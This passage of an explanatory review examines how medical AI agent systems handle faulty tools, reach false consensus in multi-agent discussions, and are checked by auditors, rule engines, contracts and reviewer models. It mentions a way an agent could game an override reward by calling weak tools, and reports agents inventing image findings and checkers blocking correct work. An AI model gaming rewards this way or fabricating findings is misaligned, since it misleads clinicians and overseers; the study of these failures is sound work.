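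Meissa did better when a tool's failure was obvious. For a patient with a broken rib, one tool kept repeating "the patient" and another crashed. Meissa still located the fracture correctly, using a third tool's report and its own reading of the image. It recovered in 10 of 14 such cases, though Chen and colleagues counted only cases they judged recoverable.

### Training an agent to weigh tools that disagree

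Developers can give an agent rules about which tool to trust. To generate training examples for Meissa, Chen and colleagues gave a larger model a written ranking of tools that varied with the question. They told it to trust the report generator over the locating tool for a tube inside the body, and to do the opposite for an object outside the body, such as a clip. Such rules are easy to inspect, but somebody has to write them and update them whenever a tool changes. They also treat every image of the same type alike, even though a tool that is usually right can be wrong about a particular patient.

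In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent to judge each X-ray separately. The agent has six tools that each score a chest X-ray for a named finding. No single tool is the most accurate on every dataset. CheXagent is the most accurate of the six on one large American dataset, at 80.8%, but is only 50.2% accurate on another, where CheXzero reaches 90.4%.

Gan and colleagues base their approach on the gap between the best single tool and an ideal selector that always picks a correct tool if there is one. They found that this gap was large and grew with each tool they added. That sounds promising, but it's partly a result of asking yes/no questions. If six tools answered by tossing a coin, at least one would be right in

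$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 98\%$$

of cases. The gap therefore doesn't show how much an agent could really gain. For that, it needs some way to recognise which tool is right.

The agent is a VLM with 7 billion parameters. It calls the tools and answers with a probability *p* that the finding is present. The correct answer *y* is 1 if the finding is there and 0 if it isn't. During training, the agent receives the reward

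$$R = \big[1 - (p - y)^2\big] + R_{\text{override}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The part in square brackets rewards probabilities close to the truth and is zero unless the agent has obtained a valid result from at least one tool. The override term adds 0.1 if the agent is right when most of the tools it called are wrong, and subtracts 0.1 if the agent is wrong when most of them are right. The format term adds 0.1 for an answer in the required form.

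Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion, but most of the tools miss it. If the agent answers 0.8, it earns 0.96 for accuracy and 0.1 for overriding the majority, or 1.06 before the format term. If it follows the majority and answers 0.2, it earns 0.36. If most of the tools had detected the effusion and the agent had still answered 0.2, it would have earned 0.26. This scoring therefore encourages the agent to disagree with the tools, but only when it's likely to be right.

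Most X-rays offer little practice at this, because the tools agree. Gan and colleagues therefore selected training cases according to how evenly the tools were split. If *n* of the six tools are right, the measure is

$$H = -\tfrac{n}{6}\log\tfrac{n}{6} - \left(1-\tfrac{n}{6}\right)\log\left(1-\tfrac{n}{6}\right)$$

This value is zero when all the tools are right or all are wrong, and highest when three are right and three are wrong. The agent practised more often on cases with a high value.

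The trained agent did better than the simpler ways of combining the tools, on average over six sets of chest X-rays:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tool (CheXzero) | 74.7% | 0.510 |
| Best tool for each finding | 73.4% | 0.518 |
| Majority vote | 77.6% | 0.528 |
| Trained agent | 82.2% | 0.578 |

The comparison with the majority vote is the most informative because both methods use several tools. It suggests that the agent learned something about when each tool fails, though it may also have benefited from processing the image directly. The gain varied across datasets. On one of the two that supplied the training images, the agent did no better than choosing the best tool for each finding, and on the hardest its F1 score was only 0.301.

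The extra practice on disagreements mattered more than the override term. On three of the datasets, the average F1 score fell by 4.5 percentage points without the practice and by 1.9 without the term. A hospital may not need all six tools. The agent was almost as accurate when limited to three tools as with all six (77.6% and 77.8% on the same three datasets). When limited to one, it scored almost the same as CheXagent alone, presumably because it nearly always chose CheXagent, which had done well on the training data.

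The mathematical argument for the override term also has a weak point. The proof treats the majority's error rate as fixed, but that rate depends on which tools the agent chooses to call. In principle, an agent could earn bonuses by calling poor tools and then overruling them. The bonus is small compared with the reward for accuracy, and the results don't suggest that this happened, but developers who raise the bonus should check for it.

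Yang and colleagues had much less success with training. They tried several common methods on models that used a web search. The largest reduction in adopted falsehoods was 4.7 percentage points, and it came with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy when the search results were correct. This may be because the researchers rewrote the results to support the same false answer, so the agent had little except its own memory to check them against. The six X-ray tools, by contrast, often disagree, and each disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong. Training an agent to compare them won't help much if all six miss the same shadow, perhaps because of a defect in the image.

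### Ignoring a tool that is right

An agent that ignored every tool would never make a commission error because of one, but the hospital would gain nothing from the tools. Opus 5's result in the radiology pilot is less impressive because it resisted the false findings mainly by making little use of the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool returned the true finding or the false one. It was right in 12 cases with the false finding. Since only two answers changed, it could have been right in at most 14 with the true finding, while an agent that copied the true finding would have been right in all 18.

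Meissa made six tool calls to answer a question about a chest X-ray that looked normal, and every result was consistent with a normal X-ray. It then described a thickened, irregular airway that no tool had reported, and chose the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long series of results made it harder for the model to keep track of the evidence.

More tool calls don't always make an agent more accurate. On the MedRAX developers' set of 2,500 questions, Meissa answered 54.2% correctly when it never used tools and 45.9% when it always did. When it could choose whether to use them, it did so for 28% of the questions, and its accuracy was 62.8%.

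How much an agent should defer depends on how good the tool is compared with the agent. Suppose that the agent alone is right with probability *a* on a yes/no question, that the tool is right with probability *t*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the tool is right is

$$P(\text{tool right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{t(1-a)}{t(1-a) + a(1-t)}$$

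If *a* is 0.72, roughly Opus 5's accuracy in the pilot, a tool that is right 90% of the time will be right in about 78% of disagreements, so the agent should usually accept the tool's answer. A tool that is right only 60% of the time will be right in about 37% of disagreements, so the agent should usually keep its own answer. When *t* equals *a*, the tool and the agent are equally likely to be right in a disagreement. Both numbers vary with the finding and the type of patient, so a hospital would need to measure them on its own X-rays.

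This is also why a test that uses only false tool results can't identify the best agent. Developers need to test the same agent with true and false results and report both. Yang and colleagues did this when they tried different instructions on six models. Telling the models to compare search results with what they already knew reduced the share of falsehoods they adopted from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered their accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption only to 70.0% but left that accuracy unchanged. If most of a hospital's tool results are correct, the second instruction is probably the better choice.

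In the radiology pilot, when the models were told to check automated findings against the image, Haiku 4.5's commission errors fell from 15 to 9 out of 18 and Sonnet 5's fell from 3 to 0 out of 15. With so few cases, these reductions could be due to chance, and Roy and colleagues didn't test whether the instruction also made the models reject correct findings.

An agent that is given a tool's measured reliability may not make good use of it. When Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label, the models still adopted 70.3% of them. If a tool has a known weakness, such as a segmentation model that marks structures that aren't there, it's safer to have an ordinary program withhold the result than to let the agent decide.

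## How teams of agents discuss a case and reach agreement

When one agent in a team accepts a false result from a tool, the others can object if they check the evidence themselves. If they agree without checking it, the team reaches a false consensus, which looks the same on the screen as agreement based on checked evidence.

### The steps of a discussion

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examine six designs for agent teams. Three of them, MedAgents and MDAgents from 2024 and ColaCare from 2025, show the usual procedure. If the hospital in the invented case used MedAgents, the discussion would run roughly like this:

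1. A recruiting agent reads the case and chooses the specialties, such as radiology, cardiology and emergency medicine. The roles should bring out different knowledge.
2. Each specialist agent analyses the case separately, so that one agent's mistake doesn't influence the others' first opinions.
3. A coordinating agent combines the opinions into one report, which gives the team a single text to accept or reject.
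4. The specialists review the report and agree or object. This is the main chance to catch an error.
5. If anyone objects, the team starts another round. It stops when everyone agrees or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, which keeps the cost and the waiting time under control.
6. A deciding agent writes the final answer.

ColaCare follows nearly the same cycle, but with roles fixed in advance. MDAgents first has a moderator sort the case by difficulty. A single agent handles a basic case. For an intermediate case, several specialists work in parallel and a deciding agent chooses between their answers. An advanced case goes through a series of small teams, each with a leader who reports to the final decision-maker.

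The other three designs vary the same procedure. In MAC, all the agents are general doctors, and a supervisor judges whether they agree. HealthcareAgent has one agent analyse the case and others review the analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. ReConcile has no coordinator, so the agents read one another's answers and then vote, and votes from more confident agents count for more.

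Each agent in such a team is an LLM or VLM that gets its role, such as cardiologist, only from its prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the agents didn't differ in training or experience, unlike the members of a hospital meeting.

### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose three agents each answer a yes/no question correctly with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is

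$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unanimous}) = \frac{(1-p)^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3}$$

If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only about 1.5% of the time, so unanimity would be strong evidence. But if the agents always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and are wrong in 20% of cases. A clinician who learns only that all three agree can't tell which situation applies.

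Agents that share a model and an image are probably closer to the second situation than the first. They agreed quickly in the tests. MedAgents and ColaCare together handled 4,790 cases, and the published figures imply that only 310 needed a second round. MAC went beyond its first round in 235 of 2,395 cases. MDAgents used a team for only 476 of its 2,395 cases, and for fewer than one in ten of those with images, because its moderator classed the rest as basic. Much of what these systems do is therefore more like asking one model several times than holding a debate.

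### How MedAgentAudit works

Zhu and colleagues designed their audit, MedAgentAudit (first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026), to find out what happens during the discussion itself.

To build a list of failures, researchers collected 3,600 logs of discussions among AI agents and had GPT-5.2 describe the errors in 720 of them. Two clinical experts merged these descriptions into ten types. Experts then labelled another 360 logs and found no errors outside these types.

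For the main test, the researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six datasets. Three contain text: American licensing exams, harder specialist exams and questions about research abstracts. The other three contain images. PathVQA has pathology pictures, while VQA-RAD and SLAKE have X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Each of the six designs answered all 600 questions with four different models, which produced the study's 14,400 cases.

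A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the log at set points in each discussion and judged whether a particular failure had occurred, without influencing the agents. It audited 12,451 cases. The cases left out were mainly questions that MDAgents gave to a single agent, which involved no teamwork.

To test the auditor, medical experts checked 20 of its positive judgements, or flags, and 20 of its negative ones for each type of failure. The last column of the table shows how many flags a majority of three experts rejected.

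| Failure | What happens | Share of cases | Flags rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | An agent reports something that isn't in the image or text | 16.63% | 7 |
| Ignored input | An agent answers without using the image or other required input | 4.59% | 3 |
| Unsuitable role | The chosen specialties don't fit the question | 22.71% | 1 |
| Missing specialist reasoning | An agent's reply contains nothing particular to its role | 42.73% | 8 |
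| Repeated first view | An agent restates a view without adding or checking anything | 98.42% | 3 |
| Unresolved conflict | Agents make incompatible claims and carry on | 9.33% | 6 |
| Suppressed minority | The majority's wrong answer displaces a correct one | 5.11% | 6 |
| Deference to a role label | The final step accepts a claim because of who made it | 28.76% | 7 |
| Overlooked contradiction | Agents choose one answer for incompatible reasons | 5.48% | 3 |
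| Self-contradiction | The answer changes between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 4 |

A case counts once, no matter how often the failure occurs in it. Each percentage is a share of only the cases that the auditor checked for that failure. For example, the 22.71% for unsuitable roles applies only to MedAgents and MDAgents, the two designs that choose specialists for each question.

### Misreadings and missing specialists

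Unsupported observations were much more common in image cases (28.8%) than in text cases (5.1%), based on adding up the published counts. The rate varied even more by model. On image questions, it was 8.35% with Gemini 3 Flash, 15.14% with GPT-5.2 and 58.05% with Qwen-3VL, a small open model. The overall rate of 16.63% is an average over very different systems, so a hospital shouldn't expect it from any particular one. The Gemini rate may be an underestimate, because the auditor runs on the same model and could misread an image in the same way.

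HealthcareAgent, in which only one agent does the initial analysis, had an unsupported observation in 10.90% of cases, compared with 21.13% for MAC, in which four agents analyse each case. But the rates per analysis were almost identical, at 10.90% and 11.12%, so these figures don't show that teams misread images more often than single models do. MAC had more cases with a misreading because more agents had a chance to make one. The extra agents would still be worth having if they corrected one another's mistakes.

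The agents need relevant expertise to do that, and the recruiting step often failed to supply it. For a slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents chose a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist. On the PathVQA questions, 78.69% of the role assignments in MedAgents and MDAgents were unsuitable. ColaCare's fixed roles did no better on these images, though its developers designed it for electronic health records.

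Even agents given a suitable role didn't always reason like specialists. In one log, an internal medicine agent called a specimen "reddish" and "moist", which takes no medical training, and didn't consider whether there had been bleeding. The overall rate for this failure was 42.73%, but it falls to about 31% without HealthcareAgent, where the auditor flagged 91.44% of cases. Experts rejected 8 of the 20 flags they checked for this failure, more than for any other.

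### From a misreading to a unanimous wrong answer

One published PathVQA case shows how a discussion can make an answer worse. An agent correctly chose option A for a picture of a specimen, but in its description it mistook the specimen's label for a "surgical clamp" and wrote that the picture showed a "surgical exposure" (tissue laid open during an operation).

The agents started their discussion from this false description, built on it in later steps, and unanimously agreed on option B, which was wrong. Testing the final answer would show one error but not its source, and testing the first agent's answer would have shown no error.

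Something similar could happen in the invented case. A radiology agent might correctly report fluid around the lung but mistake the wire of a heart monitor for a chest drain. A cardiology agent that reads this description could reasonably conclude that somebody is already treating the fluid. The team might then agree that the woman needs no urgent treatment. To prevent this, an agent would have to check the X-ray again for a drain.

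In another case, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, on a scan, but two other agents considered them normal and the coordinating agent kept the majority's answer. With a pelvic scan, the coordinating agent instead overruled two specialist agents that chose answer A and adopted B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. A simple rule can't solve both problems, because always following the majority would miss the enlarged ventricles, while always following the radiology agent would favour one copy of the model because of a word in its prompt.

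The 5.11% rate for suppressed minorities may seem low because the agents agreed from the beginning in most cases, and a case can count only if at least one agent had the right answer and the majority had a wrong one. The team could have avoided the error in each case that counted, since an agent had already found the right answer. It would be more useful to know how often a correct minority prevailed when there was one.

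Agreement on the answer can hide disagreement about the reasons. In a question on cancer staging, three specialist agents all chose option E but used incompatible rules for counting affected lymph nodes. The coordinating agent described this as a difference in terminology. An exam gives full marks for the right letter, but a doctor who applied the wrong rule to the next patient might choose the wrong treatment.

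### What the auditor gets wrong

The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags they checked, or 24%. If they would reject the same proportion throughout the study, some of the rates are too high. They confirmed 13 of the 20 flags they checked for deference to a role label, which would lower that rate from 28.76% to about 19%. This correction is rough, because a case with several flags is more likely to contain at least one real failure. The experts also disagreed among themselves at times, and their agreement score for deference to a role label was only 0.484.

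The auditor also misses failures, which can matter more than its false flags. The experts found unsupported observations in 2 of the 20 analyses (10%) that the auditor passed. Overall, the auditor flagged about 104 of every 1,000 analyses. If experts would confirm 65% of those flags, about 68 are real. If 10% of the other 896 analyses also contain an unsupported observation, the auditor missed about 90, more than the 68 it found.

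The published sensitivity (also called recall) for this failure is 87%, but by the rough calculation above, the auditor would detect only about 43% of the real failures. The published figure comes from a sample in which half the analyses had flags. In the full study only about a tenth did, so there were far more unflagged analyses in which a failure could have been missed. Two cases out of 20 are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true rate of unsupported observations could be higher or lower than the published one.

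### Is repeating a view an error?

The most striking figure in the study, 98.42% for repeated first views, is also the easiest to misread. The auditor usually checks several replies in each case, and one repetition is enough for the case to count. Of the individual replies, it flagged 86.89%. With three independent checks at that rate, the chance of at least one flag would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.8689)^3 \approx 99.8\%$$

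so a figure close to 100% is almost inevitable.

A careful reviewer may repeat a first opinion because it is correct and complete. Zhu and colleagues define the failure as restating a view without checking the evidence, but the auditor can judge this only from what the agent writes. An agent that looked at the X-ray again and one that didn't might both write "I agree that there is an effusion".

One published example concerned the use of ultrasound to reach a vein in the neck. Ultrasound had helped 52 patients but made no difference for the other 188, so the right answer for the whole group was "maybe". The reviewing agent kept repeating the benefit in the smaller group. In another example, about a study of inserting breathing tubes in helicopters, the reviewer instead added a reason to doubt the first opinion, pointing out that two tubes had gone into the gullet and that 30 attempts might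 be too few to dismiss this.

The high rate is therefore good evidence that discussions rarely add information. It isn't evidence that 98.42% of them do harm.

### Do the agents become more deferential in later rounds?

According to Zhu and colleagues, deference to role labels grows stronger as a discussion continues. The published percentages support this at first sight, but they rest on very different numbers of cases. The counts below follow from the percentages and the study's other tables:

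| Round | Times a coordinating agent combined the opinions | Deference to a role label | Overlooked contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 4,800 | 35.30% | 3.39% |
| Second | 310 | 63.23% | 53.23% |
| Third | 96 | 68.75% | 69.79% |

Only cases in which the agents still disagree reach a second round, and these are probably harder. Suppose the 310 cases had a deference rate of 63.23% from the beginning. The remaining cases would then need a first-round rate of only

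$$\frac{0.3530 \times 4802 - 0.6323 \times 310}{4802 - 310} \approx 33.4\%$$

to produce the published 35.30%. The rate would rise from the first round to the second even if no agent had changed its behaviour. For overlooked contradictions, the number of flags barely changed, from about 163 in the first round to 165 in the second. The percentage rose so steeply because the total number of cases fell.

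The mix of systems changes too, since MedAgents supplied most of the later rounds. But its own deference rate also rose, from 42.4% to 69.6% and then 72.1%, so the mix can't fully explain the increase. To separate the effect of hard cases from growing deference, the researchers would have to follow the same cases from round to round. Until someone does this, the later rates show that long discussions often end badly, but not whether their length is the cause.

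### Did the discussions improve the answers?

The same study compares each team with its underlying model working alone. Across all questions and models, the single models answered 73.7% correctly. ColaCare and MAC reached 74.3%, MDAgents 74.0%, ReConcile 73.6%, MedAgents 73.3% and HealthcareAgent 70.2%. Five of the six designs made almost no difference on average, though they required many more calls to the model.

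Individual results changed more than the averages, in both directions. Qwen-3VL answered 77% of the SLAKE questions correctly on its own and 87% in ColaCare. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models in the test, answered 77% of the questions about research abstracts correctly on its own but only 67% to 72% in the six teams. Each of these results comes from 100 questions, so some of the differences will be due to chance. Still, the teams don't seem to be a dependable improvement, because a hospital can't predict whether a discussion will help.

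### The stroke-treatment study

Results from research on emergency stroke care are more favourable. Doctors have to decide quickly whether a patient needs a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot, or neither. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system for this decision on 1,776 past cases from two hospitals, 144 published case reports and 161 newly enrolled patients.

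The system has three agents. The first summarises the record. The second applies four steps that specialists derived from clinical guidelines. The third chooses one of four options: clot-dissolving treatment, clot removal, standard medical treatment, or a condition that isn't this type of stroke.

The system reduced the average share of cases with hallucinations (invented information) from 33.6% with single models to 20.6%, and the share with an important omission from 38.5% to 24.5%. Treatment recommendations also became more accurate. On the combined cases, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.5% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 57.0% to 69.5% with Baichuan-M1-14B, a much smaller model.

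These gains on real patients' records are substantial, but one in five cases still had a hallucination and about one in four had an omission. Those rates are too high to let a system choose emergency treatment without close supervision.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from having several agents. The single models answered in free text, and an automatic grader decided whether they were right. The multi-agent system had four fixed options and a guideline to follow. DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, wrote the summaries, so a small model in the system had help that it lacked alone. A single model with the same summary, guideline and options might do equally well.

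Yan and colleagues also gave the system's recommendations to physicians, who made correct treatment decisions in 88.6% of cases with this help and 73.1% without it. That is encouraging for the system as a whole, but no physicians in the comparison received help from a single model, so it can't show that the multi-agent design caused the improvement.

### When someone outside the team makes a suggestion

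Clinicians may want to join a discussion, not just receive its result. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, September 2026) reports how outside suggestions affected a simulated consultation. A doctor agent questions a patient agent for ten turns, can order tests and can then consult a specialist agent for up to five more turns. All the agents run on GPT-4.1, including the one that wrote the suggestions. No human took part in the discussions, despite the paper's title.

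The researchers had the doctor agent name its best diagnosis after every turn and measured how similar each diagnosis was to the previous one. They inserted suggestions where the diagnosis had changed most. Each suggestion named a specialty and a type of disease to consider, sometimes with a reason. The agent that wrote the suggestions had the correct diagnosis, so it could deliberately give good or bad advice.

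The table gives the share of correct final diagnoses in the main test, which used about 50 cases, and in a smaller test with 25 cases and suggestions during the conversation with the patient:

| Suggestion | Main test | Smaller test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| Correct, without a reason | 56% | 60% |
| Correct, with a reason | 60% | 64% |
| Wrong, without a reason | 48% | 32% |
| Wrong, with a reason | 48% | 32% |

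In the main test, a good suggestion with a reason added ten points, or about five cases, while a bad one reduced correct diagnoses by only one. Liu and colleagues describe these effects as nearly symmetrical despite this difference. In the smaller test, good suggestions made almost no difference, but bad ones reduced correct diagnoses from 15 to 8. This is a fall of 28 points, far more than the loss of up to 6% mentioned in the abstract. With so few cases, the study can show that a suggestion sometimes changes the diagnosis, but not how large the effect usually is.

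When the doctor agent had clear evidence, it could resist a bad suggestion. One patient had a fever, confusion and stiffness, and was taking haloperidol, a drug for psychosis. The suggestion was viral encephalitis, a brain infection. The doctor agent agreed to consider the infection but pointed to the haloperidol and kept a dangerous reaction to the drug as a strong possibility.

Good suggestions also had a drawback, because they made the doctor agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. Bad suggestions led to more tests and more disagreement between the two agents. If a senior doctor in the invented case told the team early that the patient had heart failure, the agents might skip the review that could have found pneumonia as well. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the agents record their first opinions before they receive the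 doctor's.

### Why the results differ

The stroke system and the teams in MedAgentAudit are both multi-agent systems, but they divide the work differently. In the stroke system, each agent has its own job and gives the next one something it didn't have, such as a shorter record or a guideline. In MedAgents or ColaCare, several copies of a model answer the same question from the same evidence, so the main new material in the discussion is what the other copies wrote. The human-intervention study fits this explanation, since the good suggestions came from an agent that had the answer and so brought in information that the doctor agent lacked.

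The type of evidence probably matters as well. The stroke system received imaging reports as text, so it never had to interpret a scan. MedAgentAudit found that most unsupported observations occurred in questions with images, where agents can build on a false description without looking at the image again.

The two studies also count errors differently. Yan and colleagues compare their system's output with that of single models. MedAgentAudit counts a failure anywhere in the discussion, even if another agent corrects it, and has no comparable error rate for a single model. We therefore can't tell which design is safer by comparing the 16.63% in one study with the 20.6% in the other.

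A direct test would give one agent and a team the same model, summary, guideline and answer options, then compare their errors. It should also include a team whose agents run on different models, since these may share fewer mistakes. Until such results exist, a hospital has more reason to add an agent that brings something new to the case than another copy with a different job title. In the invented case, a second radiology agent would be more useful if it received the X-ray itself and gave its opinion before reading the first agent's description.

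## Automatic checks, and the faults they share with what they check

Agreement within a team of similar agents is a weak check, so a hospital can put separate ones between the steps. In the invented case, one could sit between the classifier and the orchestrator, and another just before the draft reaches the clinician. The common types differ mainly in what they compare:

| Check | Input | Test | Output | Blind spot |
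|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A message or proposed entry, with file details | Do the format, unit, date, patient and examination match? | Pass, or block with a reason | A false statement in the right format |
| Written contract | A hand-off and a list of agreed values and limits | Does the hand-off keep to the list? | Pass, warning or halt | Anything the list omits or gets wrong |
| Visual validator | A claimed finding and the image | Does the image contain signs for or against it? | A confidence level with reasons | Findings that no tool claimed |
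| Second model as reviewer | A draft and its sources | Do the sources support each statement? | Approval or objection | False sources, and errors that both models make |
| Comparison | Two answers to one question | Do they match? | Match or mismatch | Two identical wrong answers |
| Stop and refer | A warning from another check | Is the warning serious enough? | The case goes to a person | Errors that set off no warning |

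### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is an ordinary program that compares one field with another, as MedGuard does with patient numbers. In the invented case, a rule could require every measurement to include its unit and X-ray number, which would stop 24 cm² from becoming 24 ml.

Rule-based checks need definite values to compare, so *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that agents pass each other forms with named fields instead of free text. A program can easily detect an empty field for the examination date, but a paragraph can omit the date without seeming incomplete.

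In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding rule-based checks to six LLM agents. The agents did paperwork tasks in a simulated radiology department, such as recording whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding. All 48 invented cases had a version with consistent records, and 43 also had a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. Eleven rules checked every entry before the system saved it.

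In one case, a CT scan unexpectedly showed a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had told the doctor. The record also held an X-ray report from the day before, noting a phone call about fluid around the lung. An agent tried to put both findings into the CT summary, which would have suggested the doctor already knew about the clot. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to tell the doctor.

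The main measure was the share of tasks with at least one serious error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care:

| Checks in use | Consistent records | Misleading statement | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system checks | 14.9% | 25.0% | 19.4% |
| Plus 11 rules | 11.5% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| Plus 11 rules and an LLM reviewer | 8.3% | 17.4% | 13.2% |

Adding eleven fixed rules to the standard checks lowered the overall rate by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5, so the effect could be due to chance. The standard checks already included some fixed rules, such as requiring every part of an entry to concern the same patient, so fixed rules as a whole probably lower the rate by more than 2.8 points.

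Requiring a source for every statement doesn't help much when the source is wrong. A rule can check that a cited letter exists, is current and belongs to the right patient, but not whether it gives the correct side for a collapsed lung. In the tasks with misleading statements, agents opened the misleading document 83% of the time, equally often with and without a serious error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited it.

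Rules also block correct work. Of the 196 entries they blocked, only 71 would have been errors. Half of the unnecessary blocks came from one rule that rejected any claim about a task's status unless another rule covered it, so a hospital could probably remove many false alarms by rewriting it.

### Written contracts between agents

Maat, a commercial product, extends fixed rules to a whole workflow. A written contract lists what the agents must preserve or obey, such as the patient's identity, required fields and permitted amounts. Before an agent receives a hand-off, Maat checks it against the contract without using a language model. In an insurance test, the contract allowed a payment of €810 but an agent passed on €1,310, so Maat halted the process before the payment agent received the figure.

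In the invented case, a contract could require that the patient's number never changes, that the effusion score stays at 0.81 from the classifier to the report writer, and that the two measurements come from different X-rays in the right order. The contract would catch a swap of the old and new measurements.

In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested her employer's product of the same name on six simulated workflows, including a hospital triage process with ten agents. She planted errors in the data and scored 522 trials, all with Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of her paper reported improvements in all six workflows. An audit then found that the scoring programs for three of them had counted every early halt as a prevented error, even if Maat had stopped correct work.

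Elina read the records of all 94 halts and published a correction. Maat had stopped a planted error in 45 cases and another genuine error in 13, and one halt was a sensible referral. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms. In hospital triage, 17 of the 22 halts were false alarms.

Two faults caused most of them. In 22 cases, warnings left over from earlier trials had switched Maat to its strictest setting. That setting required provenance but checked only one place for it, so Maat missed provenance that the agents had recorded elsewhere. In another eight, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no declared allergies, as a missing one. The distinction matters in medicine, and a contract has to record it explicitly.

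When Elina kept only the trials in which Maat let the work finish or stopped it for a genuine error, scores rose by between 7.7% and 29.1% in five workflows and barely changed in software development. The hospital gain of 11.1% came from 9 of 25 pairs of trials. When she counted every halt without a confirmed error as failed work, four of the six workflows scored lower with Maat than without it, and hospital triage fell the most, by 60.8%. The second calculation is closer to a hospital's experience, because somebody has to restart a triage case that stopped for no reason. Elina has fixed the faults but has so far tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

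Maat always gives the same verdict for the same hand-off and settings, which makes its mistakes easier to find, but the verdict can still be wrong.

### Looking for the finding in the image

Rules and contracts don't examine the image itself. Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CXRAgent*, built a validator for this purpose. It handles each statement from a chest X-ray tool in four steps:

1. It restates the claim in a standard format.
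2. It looks for signs in the image that support the claim. For an effusion, this could be a blunted angle between the diaphragm and the ribs.
3. It looks for signs against the claim, including expected signs that are absent.
4. It gives the claim high, medium or low confidence.

If confidence is low, the system sets the claim aside and tries another tool. If doubt remains, it mentions the discrepancy in the report. In one example, a tool reported an over-inflated part of the lung. The validator found neither the extra darkness nor the flattened diaphragm that should accompany it, and rated the claim as poorly supported.

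On CheXbench, a set of chest X-ray questions, tools alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.9% to 60.5%, and adding the validator raised it to 64.3%. With Qwen-VL-Max as the orchestrator, tools alone raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.0%, and adding the validator raised it to 65.4%. The validator therefore seems to make the tools more useful, especially for GPT-4o.

Lou and colleagues also tested it with deliberately conflicting claims. Each question had four possible diagnoses, and the system received all four as if separate tools had reported them. The first column of percentages below comes from their main experiment, in which the orchestrator worked without tools:

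| Source of X-rays | Orchestrator | No tools | Four conflicting claims | Conflicting claims and validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | GPT-4o | 29.7% | 25.6% | 27.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL-Max | 31.7% | 26.1% | 31.8% |
| CheXpert | GPT-4o | 49.7% | 42.0% | 46.2% |
| CheXpert | Qwen-VL-Max | 51.4% | 43.7% | 45.6% |

The validator helped every time, but the system never did meaningfully better than the orchestrator with no tools, and random guessing would score 25%. This makes sense because the orchestrator itself does the validation, from the same image, without a separate vision model. The validator can therefore remove some of the confusion that bad tools cause, but it is likely to repeat the orchestrator's own misreadings.

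Some systems also check the finished report. *CheXPoT* (2026) describes a program that checks a report's findings against the X-ray and rewrites the report without the unsupported ones. In *CogRad* (2026), a verifier scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and can send the report back up to twice, and the system re-examines suspicious regions each time. This may be valuable because a check that only tests existing sentences can't catch an effusion the report never mentions.

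### A second model as reviewer

The LLM reviewer in Eminovic and colleagues' test received each proposed entry and every document the agent could open. It objected, for example, if an entry stated a possible finding as definite or ignored a contradiction between sources. It lowered the rate of serious errors by another 3.5 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3). Together, the rules and the reviewer removed about a third of the serious errors.

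The rules and reviewer also objected to many correct entries. Together they blocked 595 entries in 546 tasks, and 404 of those blocks were unnecessary. That is about 74 unnecessary blocks per 100 tasks, or roughly 12 for every task spared a serious error. The share of tasks completed correctly didn't fall, because the agents could revise their entries. But one agent had four correct summaries blocked in a row and never saved one.

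Eminovic and colleagues tested a larger reviewer for two of the agents, replacing Gemma-4-31B, which is small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The larger reviewer blocked about half as many entries, but a similar share of its blocks was unnecessary and serious errors didn't decrease. They suggest that the remaining errors came from misleading content that looked well supported. That seems plausible, though a single run with two agents can't rule out a modest benefit. The choice of agent mattered more than any of the checks. With only the standard checks, serious errors occurred in 7.3% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the agent and 27.1% when GLM-5.3 was.

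A hospital might also hope to gain certainty by adding reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten LLM judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

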